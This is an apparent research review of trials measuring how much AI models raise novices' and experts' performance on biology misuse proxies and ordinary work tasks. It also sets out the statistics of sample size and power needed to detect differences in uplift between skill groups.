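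The headline odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) combines both groups and corresponds to a rise in accuracy from about 5% to 17%. The interval is fairly narrow because participants answered many questions, but the written results come from only ten people, most of them paid staff. Some participants in the study also had experience testing language models. Participants were beginners in biology but not necessarily in using AI, and a beginner in both might gain less.

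The ten participants alternated between working with and without the AI on successive questions, rather than receiving it at random. Each person worked in both conditions, so the conditions did not differ in participants' ability. However, a participant who learned something from a model on one question could apply it to the next question without AI, which would make the measured uplift too small.

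The study also includes experts, who could use any resources except AI or colleagues to answer the questions. Here are the average scores on two of the tests.

| Test | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Experts with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | Not tested |
| Solving virology problems | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | Not tested |

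Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores, including these two. This doesn't show that novices gain more from AI than experts do, because the comparison doesn't include experts' scores with AI. On the pathogen test, novices with AI beat experts by 10.3 points, which is the novices' uplift of 30.9 points minus the 20.6 points by which experts led novices when neither group had AI. With AI, experts could have scored 35%, 55% or 75%, a gain of 4, 24 or 44 points, and every figure in the other columns would be the same.

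The novices' scores show that a person without training can now exceed the average unaided expert on some written tests, which matters for estimating how many people could acquire expert-level knowledge. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half. More time might have raised the experts' scores and narrowed the novices' lead.

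### Experts and novices with the same model

To estimate how uplift differs between novices and experts, researchers need four groups: novices and experts, each with and without AI. The model, task and time allowed must also stay the same. This table shows which groups each trial included.

| Trial | Less skilled users | Experts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 25 without AI, 25 with standard GPT-4 | 25 without AI, 25 with research-only GPT-4 | Accuracy +0.25 for students and +0.88 for experts, out of 10 |
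| Anthropic's 2025 planning trial | Groups of 8 to 10 contractors, with and without AI | None | Notable uplift, according to Zhang and colleagues |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 5 without AI, 5 with AI | None | Too small to estimate an effect |
| Hong and colleagues | 76 without AI, 77 with AI | None | Core tasks 6.6% without AI, 5.2% with AI |
| Zhang and colleagues, written tests | 10 people, each in both conditions | Without AI only | Up to +31 points for novices on the two tests above |
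| Zhang and colleagues, coding and virology | 47 people, split between conditions | None | From −5 to +61 points, depending on the task |

Only OpenAI's trial tested both skilled people and novices with and without AI, and it gave the two groups different versions of GPT-4. The two laboratory trials in the table recruited only novices, so the gap in evidence is largest for hands-on work, where the multi-step account predicts that skilled people could gain far more than novices.

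Anthropic has reportedly tested PhD-level biologists too. In a 2025 trial, experts with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task as experts with only the internet. In a 2026 trial with 33 people, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were 0.64 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 without it. These results suggest experts can gain substantially from recent models on written tasks, but the trials didn't include novices doing the same work.

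Comparing novices in one trial with experts in another does not isolate the effect of skill. Zhang and colleagues' novices went from about 5% to 17%, a 12-point gain and a ratio of 3.4. Anthropic's experts went from 37% to 64%, a 27-point gain and a ratio of 1.7. The experts seem to gain more in points and the novices more as a ratio, but the experts also had a newer model and different questions, and their markers gave partial credit for a written protocol instead of scoring short answers.

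It is also unclear how much experts would gain from AI in the laboratory. They might gain more than novices if, as Hong and colleagues suggest, novices ask poor questions and miss bad answers. But experts already know much of what a model could tell them. Hong and colleagues could have tested which effect is larger by adding experienced laboratory workers to both arms, though the tasks might have been too easy for those workers to show a gain.

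## How does the gain from AI vary with skill in ordinary work?

Economists have often compared how much the same AI helps strong and weak workers in the same job, a comparison the misuse trials lack. Their studies are also much larger, because the work is harmless and companies are willing to test their own staff. But their results differ on who gains most, partly because of the tasks and partly because of how researchers sorted people by skill.

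### Where weaker workers gained more

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages to guide them through conversations with customers. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. In the 2023 version of the paper, novices gained 34%. The most skilled agents gained little.

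According to BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI*, a bank's summary of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by speed, share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction, then averaged the three ranks. The lowest-ranked fifth gained the most from the AI assistant. This fits the idea that the assistant passes on the habits of the best agents, who have little to learn from it. The study also found the largest gains on moderately rare problems, which agents seldom see but still appear often enough in the system's training data.

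A staged rollout is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because agents who got the assistant early may have differed from those who got it late. Also, some agents will rank low because of a bad month and would have improved without AI. Their recovery looks like a gain from the assistant unless the researchers rank agents who don't yet have it in the same way and compare the two groups. But if the pattern is real, it holds on any scale, because a group that gains a third must gain more than a group that gains nothing.

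In the consultant experiment from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 385 of the 758 participants worked on 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.38, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.68, and those who also had a short introduction to prompting averaged 5.86. The researchers split participants into a top half and a bottom half by their scores on a similar task they had first done without AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) puts the improvement at about 43% for the bottom half and 17% for the top half.

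These percentages may not reflect a difference in the effect of AI. The published analysis compares each half's score with AI to the same people's earlier score without it, and leaves out the control group. People who score in the bottom half of a single test do so partly through bad luck, so they tend to do better next time whether or not they have AI. For example, if AI added exactly 1.3 points to everyone's score, and a person who scored one point higher on the first task scored only a quarter of a point higher on the second, the bottom half would still improve more than the top half.

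| | Bottom half | Top half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First task, without AI | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Second task, if they had no AI | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Second task, with AI | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| True effect of AI | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Apparent improvement between tasks | +1.6 (40%) | +1.0 (21%) |

The apparent gap is close to the reported one, even though AI helps both halves equally. Assuming a quarter of a point is also generous, because in the experiment a consultant who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second, after adjusting for access to AI.

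The example doesn't prove that the bottom half gained no more than the top half. The researchers could check by comparing the bottom half of the treated consultants with the bottom half of the 130 in the control group, who also did both tasks. Scores also varied more among consultants with AI than among those without it, which is evidence against the simple view that AI levels everyone's performance. The standard deviation was 0.45 in the control group, 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.52 with GPT-4 and the introduction.

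Cruces and colleagues' own experiment avoids the problem because it sorted people by education, which doesn't depend on how well someone performs on a particular day. They recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina and randomly gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Participants read an email from a fictional boss, worked through several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. People in the less educated group had either never started a degree after high school or completed less than half of one. Scores below are in standard deviations from the average of less educated people without AI.

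| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less educated (520 people) | 0 | 1.24 | +1.24 |
| More educated (654 people) | 0.55 | 1.38 | +0.83 |

AI cut the gap between more and less educated people by three-quarters, from 0.55 to 0.14. This is strong evidence that less educated people gained more on this task, which took about 20 minutes and needed no specialist knowledge. But a skill gap remained when everyone answered follow-up questions without AI. Among people who had used the assistant, the less educated were 0.20 behind the more educated.

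A British experiment seems to contradict this result. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, encouraged about half of 1,041 working-age adults to use ChatGPT on three reading and writing tasks and told the others not to. ChatGPT raised scores on every task without narrowing the differences between education groups, but Cruces and colleagues point out that those groups performed equally well without AI, so there was no gap to narrow.

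Haslberger and colleagues also measured the spread of scores as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio fell on two tasks and rose on the third. But it falls whenever everyone gains the same number of points. For example, if the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1, the ratio is 0.40, and it drops to 0.29 after everyone gains a point. The ratio fell on the two tasks with the largest average gains, so the fall may not mean that weaker participants caught up.

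Weaker workers also gained more from AI in other experiments that Cruces and colleagues review. In a trial of 444 college-educated professionals doing writing tasks, those who did worse at baseline gained more from ChatGPT. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, in which a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger effects for less experienced developers.

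### Where stronger users gained more

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and the rest static training guides. They then tracked revenue and profit for about two and a half months. The average effect was indistinguishable from zero. But owners whose businesses were doing well at the start may have gained over 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly ended up nearly 10% worse off.

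Bad luck at the start can't easily explain this difference, because the researchers assigned the adviser at random, so struggling owners with and without it should have recovered equally. Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, says weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. Stronger owners tended to choose advice that fitted their circumstances.

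Past business performance is only a rough measure of skill. A shop may do well because it is on a busy street, and an owner with savings can carry out advice that a struggling owner can't afford. The trial therefore shows that AI's effect varied with past business performance, but not necessarily with skill.

AI can also favour stronger workers, depending on how it fits into a job. *The impact of GenAI on jobs and work organization*, a review of empirical research, describes a telemarketing experiment in which AI found likely customers and people did the persuading, so everyone's results depended more on their skill at persuasion. This raised the performance of stronger sales agents but could leave weaker ones with a higher share of difficult cases.

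The largest dataset comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 in which people used Claude Code, an AI agent that can write files and run commands. A model rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from each transcript, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. A session counted as a verified success if the model classified it as having achieved the user's goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests.

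| | Sessions rated novice | Sessions rated intermediate or above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up with no code written, among sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Anthropic's analysts compared sessions matched on type of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated software professionals from everyone else. Even so, their table doesn't show that experts gain more from the tool, because it doesn't include success rates without AI. The experts succeeded about 30% of the time with AI, which would be an uplift of about 25 points if they would have succeeded 5% of the time alone, or about 5 points if 25%.

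The ratings may also partly reflect how well the session went. Directions may look more precise when a session runs smoothly, so equally skilled people could get different ratings depending on whether they succeeded. Sorting a trial's participants by how much they chat causes a similar bias. Occupation is much harder for a session to change, and success varied less with it. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and everyone else in about 26%. But occupation is a poor guide to expertise in a particular task. An accountant may know exactly what a script for reconciling accounts has to do without being able to write one. To estimate how the gain from AI varies with skill, Anthropic would need to test people's skill before the session and compare them with a group working without the agent.

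Cruces and colleagues list other studies in which stronger users gained more from AI. One followed more than 160,000 developers and found that the gains went mostly to experienced ones. In a university debating competition, AI improved the performance of higher-ability participants more.

### How close novices come to specialists

Two further studies compare people working outside their own field with specialists. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants data-science problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve alone. One group got ChatGPT and training in how to use it, and the control group got training in public resources such as the programming site Stack Overflow. For comparison, professional data scientists did the same problems without AI.

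With ChatGPT, the consultants scored 49 points higher than the control group on the coding problem, 20 points higher on the statistics problem and 17 points higher on the prediction problem. As a group, they still scored below the data scientists. Consultants who already had some coding skill matched the data scientists on coding and statistics, but not on prediction. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group did no better than the control group at answering technical questions without AI, and was worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve.

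One limitation, shared with Zhang and colleagues' biology trial, is that the specialists never had AI. The consultants with some coding skill may also have started closer to the data scientists' level, so their better final scores don't show that they gained more than the other consultants. Only 487 of 986 participants submitted work, so the two arms may contain different kinds of people.

*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes a study of 78 employees at a financial trading company who wrote investment articles with AI's help. Web analysts, whose job was to write these articles, scored 3.96 out of 5 for writing. Marketing staff scored 3.92, and software developers and data scientists scored 3.42. All three groups scored between 4.05 and 4.18 for outlining. There were only 12 web analysts, and the scores measure how well each group did with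 AI, not how much AI improved its work.

### What separates the two patterns?

Here are the studies that bear most directly on the skill gradient.

| Study | How researchers measured skill | Random access to AI? | Who gained more | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Job performance | No, staged rollout | Weaker agents | Low rank may be partly bad luck |
| *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* | One earlier task | Yes | Weaker consultants | Skill comparison omits the control group |
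| Cruces and colleagues | Education | Yes | Less educated people | One short, general task |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Education and occupation | Yes | No clear difference between groups | Education groups were equal without AI |
| Otis and colleagues | Earlier business performance | Yes | Stronger businesses | Performance also reflects money and location |
| Anthropic | Rating from the session | No | Unknown, as nobody worked without AI | Success may affect the rating |

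Some of these gradients could disappear under a better analysis. The Argentine and Kenyan gradients are less likely to, because in both trials the researchers assigned AI at random and sorted people by something they measured beforehand. These two gradients point in opposite directions, so the effect of skill on uplift differs between settings.

*Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), a guide to this research, contrasts AI that recommends, which has mostly helped weaker workers, with AI that acts, which seems to favour people who understand the problem. The two stronger trials don't fit this contrast. The Kenyan assistant only gave advice, yet the stronger owners gained. In the Argentine trial, the assistant could write much of the reply itself, but the less educated participants gained more.

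The guide's other suggestion, to ask who has to supply the judgment, works better. The materials for the Argentine task contained everything needed, so a good answer from the assistant was good for anyone. In Kenya, whether a price cut was wise depended on facts about the business that only the owner could weigh. But people fitted this explanation to a few studies after seeing the results, and nobody has yet tested it by varying the need for judgment within one trial.

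Literature reviews don't resolve the question either. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combined many studies and estimated an average productivity gain of 17%, with large differences between studies. Combining the skill gradients would be harder, because one study defines "low-skilled" by education and another by last quarter's results. Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, notes that controlled studies, which direct people to use AI and usually train them, tend to find larger gains for less experienced workers. But the people who choose to use AI are mostly higher-skilled and better paid. Most of a population's total gain may therefore go to skilled people, even if using AI helps unskilled people more.

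### What carries over to misuse

Under the latent-skill account, a harder task can shift the larger gain from novices to experts, and the Argentine result could reverse in the same way. If we assume that scores in the Argentine trial follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 in all four groups, we can calculate how many people would reach different passing scores set above the average of less educated people without AI.

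| Height of the bar | Less educated, without and with AI | More educated, without and with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% to 89% (+39 points) | 71% to 92% (+21 points) |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% to 22% (+20 points) | 7.3% to 27% (+20 points) |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.1% to 3.9% (+3.8 points) | 0.7% to 5.3% (+4.6 points) |

The average gains are the same in every row, but the less educated group gains more successes when the bar for success is low, and the more educated group gains more when it is high. This reversal matters for misuse because workplace studies usually measure how well or quickly people do things that most of them can already do, while success at the harmful tasks that worry developers is rare.

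The work in these studies also differs from laboratory work. Support agents, consultants and the Argentine participants did everything at a computer. The Kenyan trial is closest to hands-on work because owners had to carry out the advice themselves, and stronger users gained more in that trial. One trial of shops and farms can't show what would happen in a laboratory, but it is a reason not to assume that the gains for weak office workers would carry over.

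Workers have employers who want them to succeed, colleagues they can ask for help, and AI tools that don't refuse to do the job. A support agent finds out within minutes whether a suggestion worked and can try another with the next customer. Someone attempting a harmful task may have to work in secret with a model that refuses some requests, and may wait weeks to learn that a step has failed. That leaves fewer chances to learn which advice to ignore, which should hurt beginners most. The model may also have seen few good examples of the task, and support agents gained most where the system had enough examples to learn from.

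Even the weakest people in these studies were not complete beginners. The support agents had passed a hiring process, and the consulting firm accepts only about 1% of applicants. A safety team can therefore infer little from their gains about how much AI would help a member of the public with no training.

The evidence on people with related skills seems more likely to carry over to misuse. With AI, consultants who knew some coding matched data scientists on two problems out of three, and marketing staff wrote almost as well as web analysts, while people from more distant fields fell short. If misuse follows the same pattern, most of the people a model brings up to specialist level will already have part of the training.

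## How many participants does it take to find a difference in uplift between groups?

A trial large enough to measure the average uplift is usually far too small to show whether novices gain more than trained users. This is because the estimate of the interaction, the difference between the two groups' effects, has a larger variance (the square of the standard error) than the estimate of the average uplift.

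Suppose N people take part, half of them with the model, and their results have a standard deviation of σ within each arm. The average result of N/2 people has a variance of σ²/(N/2). Uplift is the difference between two such averages, and the variances add up even though we subtract the averages:

Var(average uplift) = σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

Now suppose that a share π of the participants are trained users, the rest are novices, and half of each group gets the model. The same formula gives a variance of 4σ²/(πN) for the trained users' uplift and 4σ²/((1−π)N) for the novices'. The gap between the two uplifts has the sum of these variances:

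Var(gap) = 4σ²/(πN) + 4σ²/((1−π)N) = (4σ²/N) × 1/(π(1−π))

So the variance of the gap is 1/(π(1−π)) times the variance of the average uplift.

| Share of people in the smaller group | Variance of the gap, relative to the average uplift | Standard error, relative to the average uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 5.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 16% | 7.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 11 times | 3.3 times |
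| 5% | 21 times | 4.6 times |

Even with equal groups, the standard error of the gap in uplift is twice that of the average uplift. With unequal groups, the size of the smaller one limits how precisely a trial can estimate the gap. If a trial has 50 experts and 50 novices, recruiting another 950 novices reduces the standard error of the gap by only 28%.

### Four times or sixteen?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers that testing an interaction takes about 4 times as many people as testing a main effect (here, the average uplift). Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, puts the figure at 16 in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Both figures are correct, but they assume gaps of different sizes. The number of people a trial needs is proportional to the variance divided by the square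 of the effect it is looking for, so

people needed for the gap ÷ people needed for the average = 1/(π(1−π)) × (average uplift ÷ gap)²

Gelman works through three cases with equal groups in a second post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction, explained* (2023).

| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Average | Gap | People needed for the gap, relative to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
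| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | Same number |

Gelman's figure of 16 matches the first row, where the gap is half the average effect, and the guidelines' figure of 4 matches the second, where the gap equals the average effect. Gelman treats the first row as normal because he is thinking of treatments whose effects are fairly stable from person to person. When a reader asked what justified that assumption, he replied that it depends on the application.

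Uplift may vary more than that. In the earlier three-group example, novices gained 6 points and trained users 20, so the 14-point gap was slightly larger than the average of the two gains. Under the substitution account, people more skilled than the model gain nothing, as in the third row. But a team that plans for a large gap will probably miss a smaller one, so it should choose the smallest gap that would change its decision and calculate the sample size from that.

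Halving the difference in uplift between groups (the interaction) quadruples the sample needed to detect it. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* lists the total sample needed to detect interactions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 standard deviations as 664, 2,656 and 10,624.

The 2026 guidelines also recommend a p-value threshold of 0.005 and, when nothing better is known, planning for an average effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting that effect with 80% power takes about 330 to 590 people. Detecting a difference in uplift between groups takes about 1,300 to 2,400 people if the difference is as large as the average effect, and about 5,300 to 9,500 if it is half as large. None of the misuse trials described earlier had more than 153 participants.

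Teams can also run into this problem when they follow up a successful trial. Suppose a trial of 50 novices with a model and 50 without had 80% power to detect the uplift. The team then repeats the trial and adds 50 experts with the model and 50 without. According to calculations on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, the second trial has only a 51% chance of detecting the difference in uplift between novices and experts, even if the experts gain nothing. If the experts gain 30% as much as the novices, the trial needs 800 people instead of 200 to reach 80% power.

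### What 153 people could show

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial gives the best real example, because growing cells had a success rate near the middle of the range: 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.688 × 0.312/77 + 0.553 × 0.447/76) = 0.078, or 7.8 points

The true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero for a study to have 80% power. An estimate is significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and 80% of estimates fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below the true effect, which gives 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8.

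| Quantity | Standard error | True size needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average uplift | 7.8 points | 22 points |
| Gap between two equal halves | 15.5 points | 44 points |
| Gap between 16% of participants and the rest | 21 points | 59 points |

The observed average uplift was about 14 points, so a 44-point gap between two halves of the participants would mean that one half gained 36 points and the other lost 8. The 16% in the last row is roughly the share who scored above 10 on the 30-point scale of biology experience, or about 24 people. A 59-point gap would require this group to lose about 36 points or gain about 63, but a group that starts near 55% can't gain more than 45.

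The team had not planned the trial to detect differences in uplift between groups. It calculated that about 150 people would give 90% power to detect an average effect of 21.6 points on the core tasks. With the same power, detecting a difference in uplift of that size between two halves of the sample would have taken roughly 600 people, and a difference half as large roughly 2,400. Even the average effect was harder to estimate than expected, because so few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with the completion rate they saw in the internet arm, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completing them.

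Finding a 10-point gap in uplift between two halves of the participants, such as 19 points for one half and 9 for the other, would take about 3,100 people. When success rates are near 50%, σ² is 0.25 and the standard error of the gap is 2/√N. Setting 10 points equal to 2.8 standard errors gives N = (2 × 2.8/0.10)² = 3,136.

| Gap in uplift | Equal groups | Smaller group is 25% | Smaller group is 10% |
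| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 points | 200 people | 260 | 540 |
| 20 points | 780 people | 1,050 | 2,200 |
| 10 points | 3,100 people | 4,200 | 8,700 |

Hong and colleagues scheduled 156 hours for each participant, so a trial of 3,100 people on the same schedule would take about 480,000 participant-hours.

The figures in the table would change at other success rates, because yes-or-no results vary less when success is rare. In the three-group example, it would take about 790 people to detect the 14-point gap between novices and trained users, and about 10,600 to detect the 4-point gap between novices and experts.

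### A null result, or a result in one group only

In a trial with a 15.5-point standard error for the gap, the result would be non-significant about 90% of the time if the true gap were 10 points and 95% of the time if it were zero. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should put the chance of no gap at 51% after a non-significant result.

This is why Hong and colleagues' non-significant interaction tests are not evidence that AI helped everyone equally. That claim needs an equivalence test, in which researchers state in advance what range of gaps is small enough to ignore, then check whether the confidence interval lies entirely inside that range. If the true gap is zero and the range is 10 points either way, an equivalence test with 80% power takes about 3,400 people, which is about as many as it takes to show that two groups differ.

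Another common mistake is to test each group separately and compare which gains are significant. Suppose novices gain 15 points and experts 9, each with a standard error of 5. The novices' gain is significant (P = 0.003) and the experts' is not (P = 0.07), so a report might conclude that the model helps only novices. But the gap between the groups is 6 points with a standard error of 7.1, which is not significant (P = 0.40). Data Colada credits Gelman and Hal Stern with explaining this fallacy and suggests it is one reason so many underpowered studies seem to have found interactions.

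The mistake is easy to make even when the groups don't differ. If two groups gain the same amount and each separate test has 80% power, one test will be significant and the other not in 32% of trials. With 50% power, this happens in half of trials.

Hong and colleagues' results contain an example. The odds ratios relating reasoning ability to success at growing cells were nearly the same in the internet and AI arms, and their test of the difference gave P = 0.90. When each arm was tested separately, however, reasoning ability significantly predicted success in the internet arm (P = 0.020) but not in the AI arm (P = 0.075). Those separate tests alone would seem to support the substitution account, in which skill stops mattering once people have the model. The 2026 guidelines ask for interaction terms instead of separate tests in each subgroup.

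### Many tests and exaggerated gaps

Researchers will want to test more than one of the characteristics that make up skill. If uplift does not vary with any of the five discussed earlier, and each is tested at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Testing all five on five tasks raises that chance to 72%. These figures assume independent tests, so the chance is somewhat lower when characteristics are correlated, as education and subject knowledge are.

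The standard correction for multiple tests is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, each result needs P < 0.01, and finding a 10-point gap with 80% power takes about 4,700 people instead of 3,100. Researchers can avoid much of this increase by naming one or two characteristics before the trial and treating the rest as exploratory. Hong and colleagues listed their tests of reasoning, biology experience and AI experience in a plan they registered before they knew who had AI. They later added a fourth test, which grouped people by how often they searched YouTube during the trial, a behavior the model could have changed.

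A researcher who tries different cutoffs between "novice" and "experienced" can run many tests without noticing. Data Colada describes a researcher who is disappointed by P = 0.14, splits the sample at the median of some characteristic and gets P = 0.048. Splitting at the median also discards information, so if skill follows a bell curve and uplift changes steadily with it, a median split needs about 1.6 times as many people as an analysis that uses the full score.

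Researchers are most tempted to look for subgroup differences when the average effect disappoints. Gelman warns against designing a study around a main effect, failing to find it, and then using interactions to rescue the study. A trial that finds no average uplift but reports uplift "among participants with chemistry degrees" is suspect unless the researchers named that group beforehand.

When a small trial finds a statistically significant difference in uplift between groups, its estimate of that difference is also too large on average. Gelman gives the example of a study with 80% power to detect the main effect, where the interaction is half as large as the main effect. The study has 10% power to detect the interaction, and the estimates that reach significance average over three times the true value.

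Suppose a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' is split into halves whose true gains differ by 10 points. The estimated gap would have to be at least 30 points to be significant, and significant estimates would average about 38 points. A developer who saw such a result might conclude that one half gained about 33 points and the other lost 5, when the true gains were about 19 and 9. About one significant estimate in 20 would show the larger gain in the group that gained less. Gelman and John Carlin call the exaggeration a type M (magnitude) error and the reversal a type S (sign) error. The 2026 guidelines call the exaggeration the winner's curse and give it as a reason for large samples.

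### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift researchers should abandon statistical power as a goal. The ten beginners in their Los Alamos pilot spent three days trying to get harmless bacteria to produce a harmless protein, and those who failed could try again. The AI arm used ChatGPT's o1 model.

| | Internet only (5 people) | Internet and ChatGPT (5 people) |
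| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 | 3 |

If ChatGPT had no effect, there would still be a 26% chance of its users leading by at least as much as they did on the first attempt. With five people per arm, a result can be statistically significant only if one arm has at least four more successes than the other, a difference of 80 percentage points.

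Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a formal test doesn't make sense, both because of the differences between people mentioned earlier and because success is too hard to measure. They would instead divide the task into segments, record the number and type of mistakes in each, and treat notes on how people use the model as an outcome as important as the success rate. They add that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies.

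Their observations show why this approach is useful. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model did not have this problem, but volunteers found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work. Success rates alone would not have shown either problem, and knowing about either could help a developer decide what a model should refuse to explain.

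But the records can't replace the numbers. On the first attempt, both arms lost the most people on the second day, which one of four passed with the internet alone and three of five with ChatGPT. The observations show that this day was the hard part, but nine people are too few to show whether ChatGPT makes it easier, because that depends on the difference between two rates. The difference is still worth estimating when people vary, since the standard error measures how much that variation matters.

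Developers also make decisions that depend on the size of the uplift. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

The Los Alamos researchers have a stronger case if they object only to significance tests. Gelman's 2023 post also says researchers should not look for statistically significant interactions, because most studies barely have the power to estimate the main effect. But he recommends reporting the estimate with its uncertainty instead, which still requires quantitative data. Hong and colleagues collected both quantitative and qualitative evidence, and the chat transcripts that Rodriguez and colleagues later read were informative partly because dozens of people had generated them. The 2026 guidelines recommend using chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to complement measured outcomes.

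Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the treatment group should be about as large as one divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. An attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would make about 100 attempts, so a success that comes once in 100 tries matters, and the study needs at least 100 people. But with 100 people, the chance of seeing even one such success is only 63%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300 people. One success in the treatment group is evidence of uplift only if people without the model would almost never succeed.

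The researchers also say they do not aim to find that uplift occurs in one population but not another. They would like a varied group of participants but accept that this requires much larger samples.

### How to need fewer people

Some designs reduce the number of people a trial needs. Each has drawbacks, and a few weaken the comparison between skill groups.

Recording only success or failure, instead of a graded score, discards most of the information when few people succeed. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the model raises everyone's score by a small amount. Here is how many more people a trial needs if researchers record only who passes a bar.

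| Share who pass | People needed, relative to using the full score |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 2.9 times |
| 5% | 4.5 times |
| 2% | 8.4 times |

Hong and colleagues used a version of this method to analyse how many steps of each task people completed. They estimated a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further, although no difference in final success was statistically significant among everyone assigned.

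But in the multi-step account, a model could help many novices get halfway without enabling any to finish, and a safety team cares most about those who finish. Intermediate measures can also be badly chosen. On the virus task, 18.2% of the AI arm met the criterion for success, but only 13.0% reached the "milestone" meant to show partial progress. The team had lowered the threshold for success after the trial, though before it knew which participants had AI.

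Testing people before the trial and adjusting for their scores reduces the number of participants needed, because it removes the variation in results that the scores predict. If the correlation between score and result within each group is ρ, the required sample shrinks by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.7 cuts the sample by about half, and 0.3 cuts it by only 9%.

The second figure is closer to what Hong and colleagues' data suggest. Reasoning ability was the best predictor of success at growing cells, and adjusting for it would reduce the number of participants needed by about a tenth. Biology experience predicted almost nothing among these beginners. A short practical test similar to the main task would probably predict better, but it takes time and may teach participants something. The 2026 guidelines recommend collecting such a measure before randomisation and using it both for adjustment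 and for forming groups.

**Crossover designs.** In a crossover trial, each person does one task with the model and a similar one without it, in random order, so they serve as their own control. If a person's two results have correlation ρ, the trial needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as one with separate arms. With a correlation of 0.5, that is a quarter, so finding a 10-point gap takes about 780 people instead of 3,100. Adding graded scores could reduce this to about 500.

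In a crossover trial, people may carry over what they learned from the model to the task they do without it, as Zhang and colleagues' participants may have done. This is a bigger problem for comparing skill groups than for estimating the average, because beginners have more to learn. Suppose the model adds 10 points for both novices and experts, but novices who use it first keep 6 points of that gain on the later task, while experts keep none. Half of the novices do the tasks in that order, so their average score without the model rises by 3 points and their measured uplift falls to 7. Experts would appear to gain more even though both groups gained the same. Crossover designs are much better suited to short computer tasks, where researchers can vary the subject between tasks, than to eight weeks of laboratory work.

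If uplift changes in a straight line with skill, the best people to recruit are those at the two ends of the skill range. A trial with half its participants 1.5 standard deviations below the average skill and half 1.5 above needs about 44% as many people as one that recruits across a bell curve. Novice-only trials do the opposite, because they cover only a narrow range of skill. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a guide from the Cambridge brain-research unit MRC CBU, notes that a narrower range reduces the power to find an interaction.

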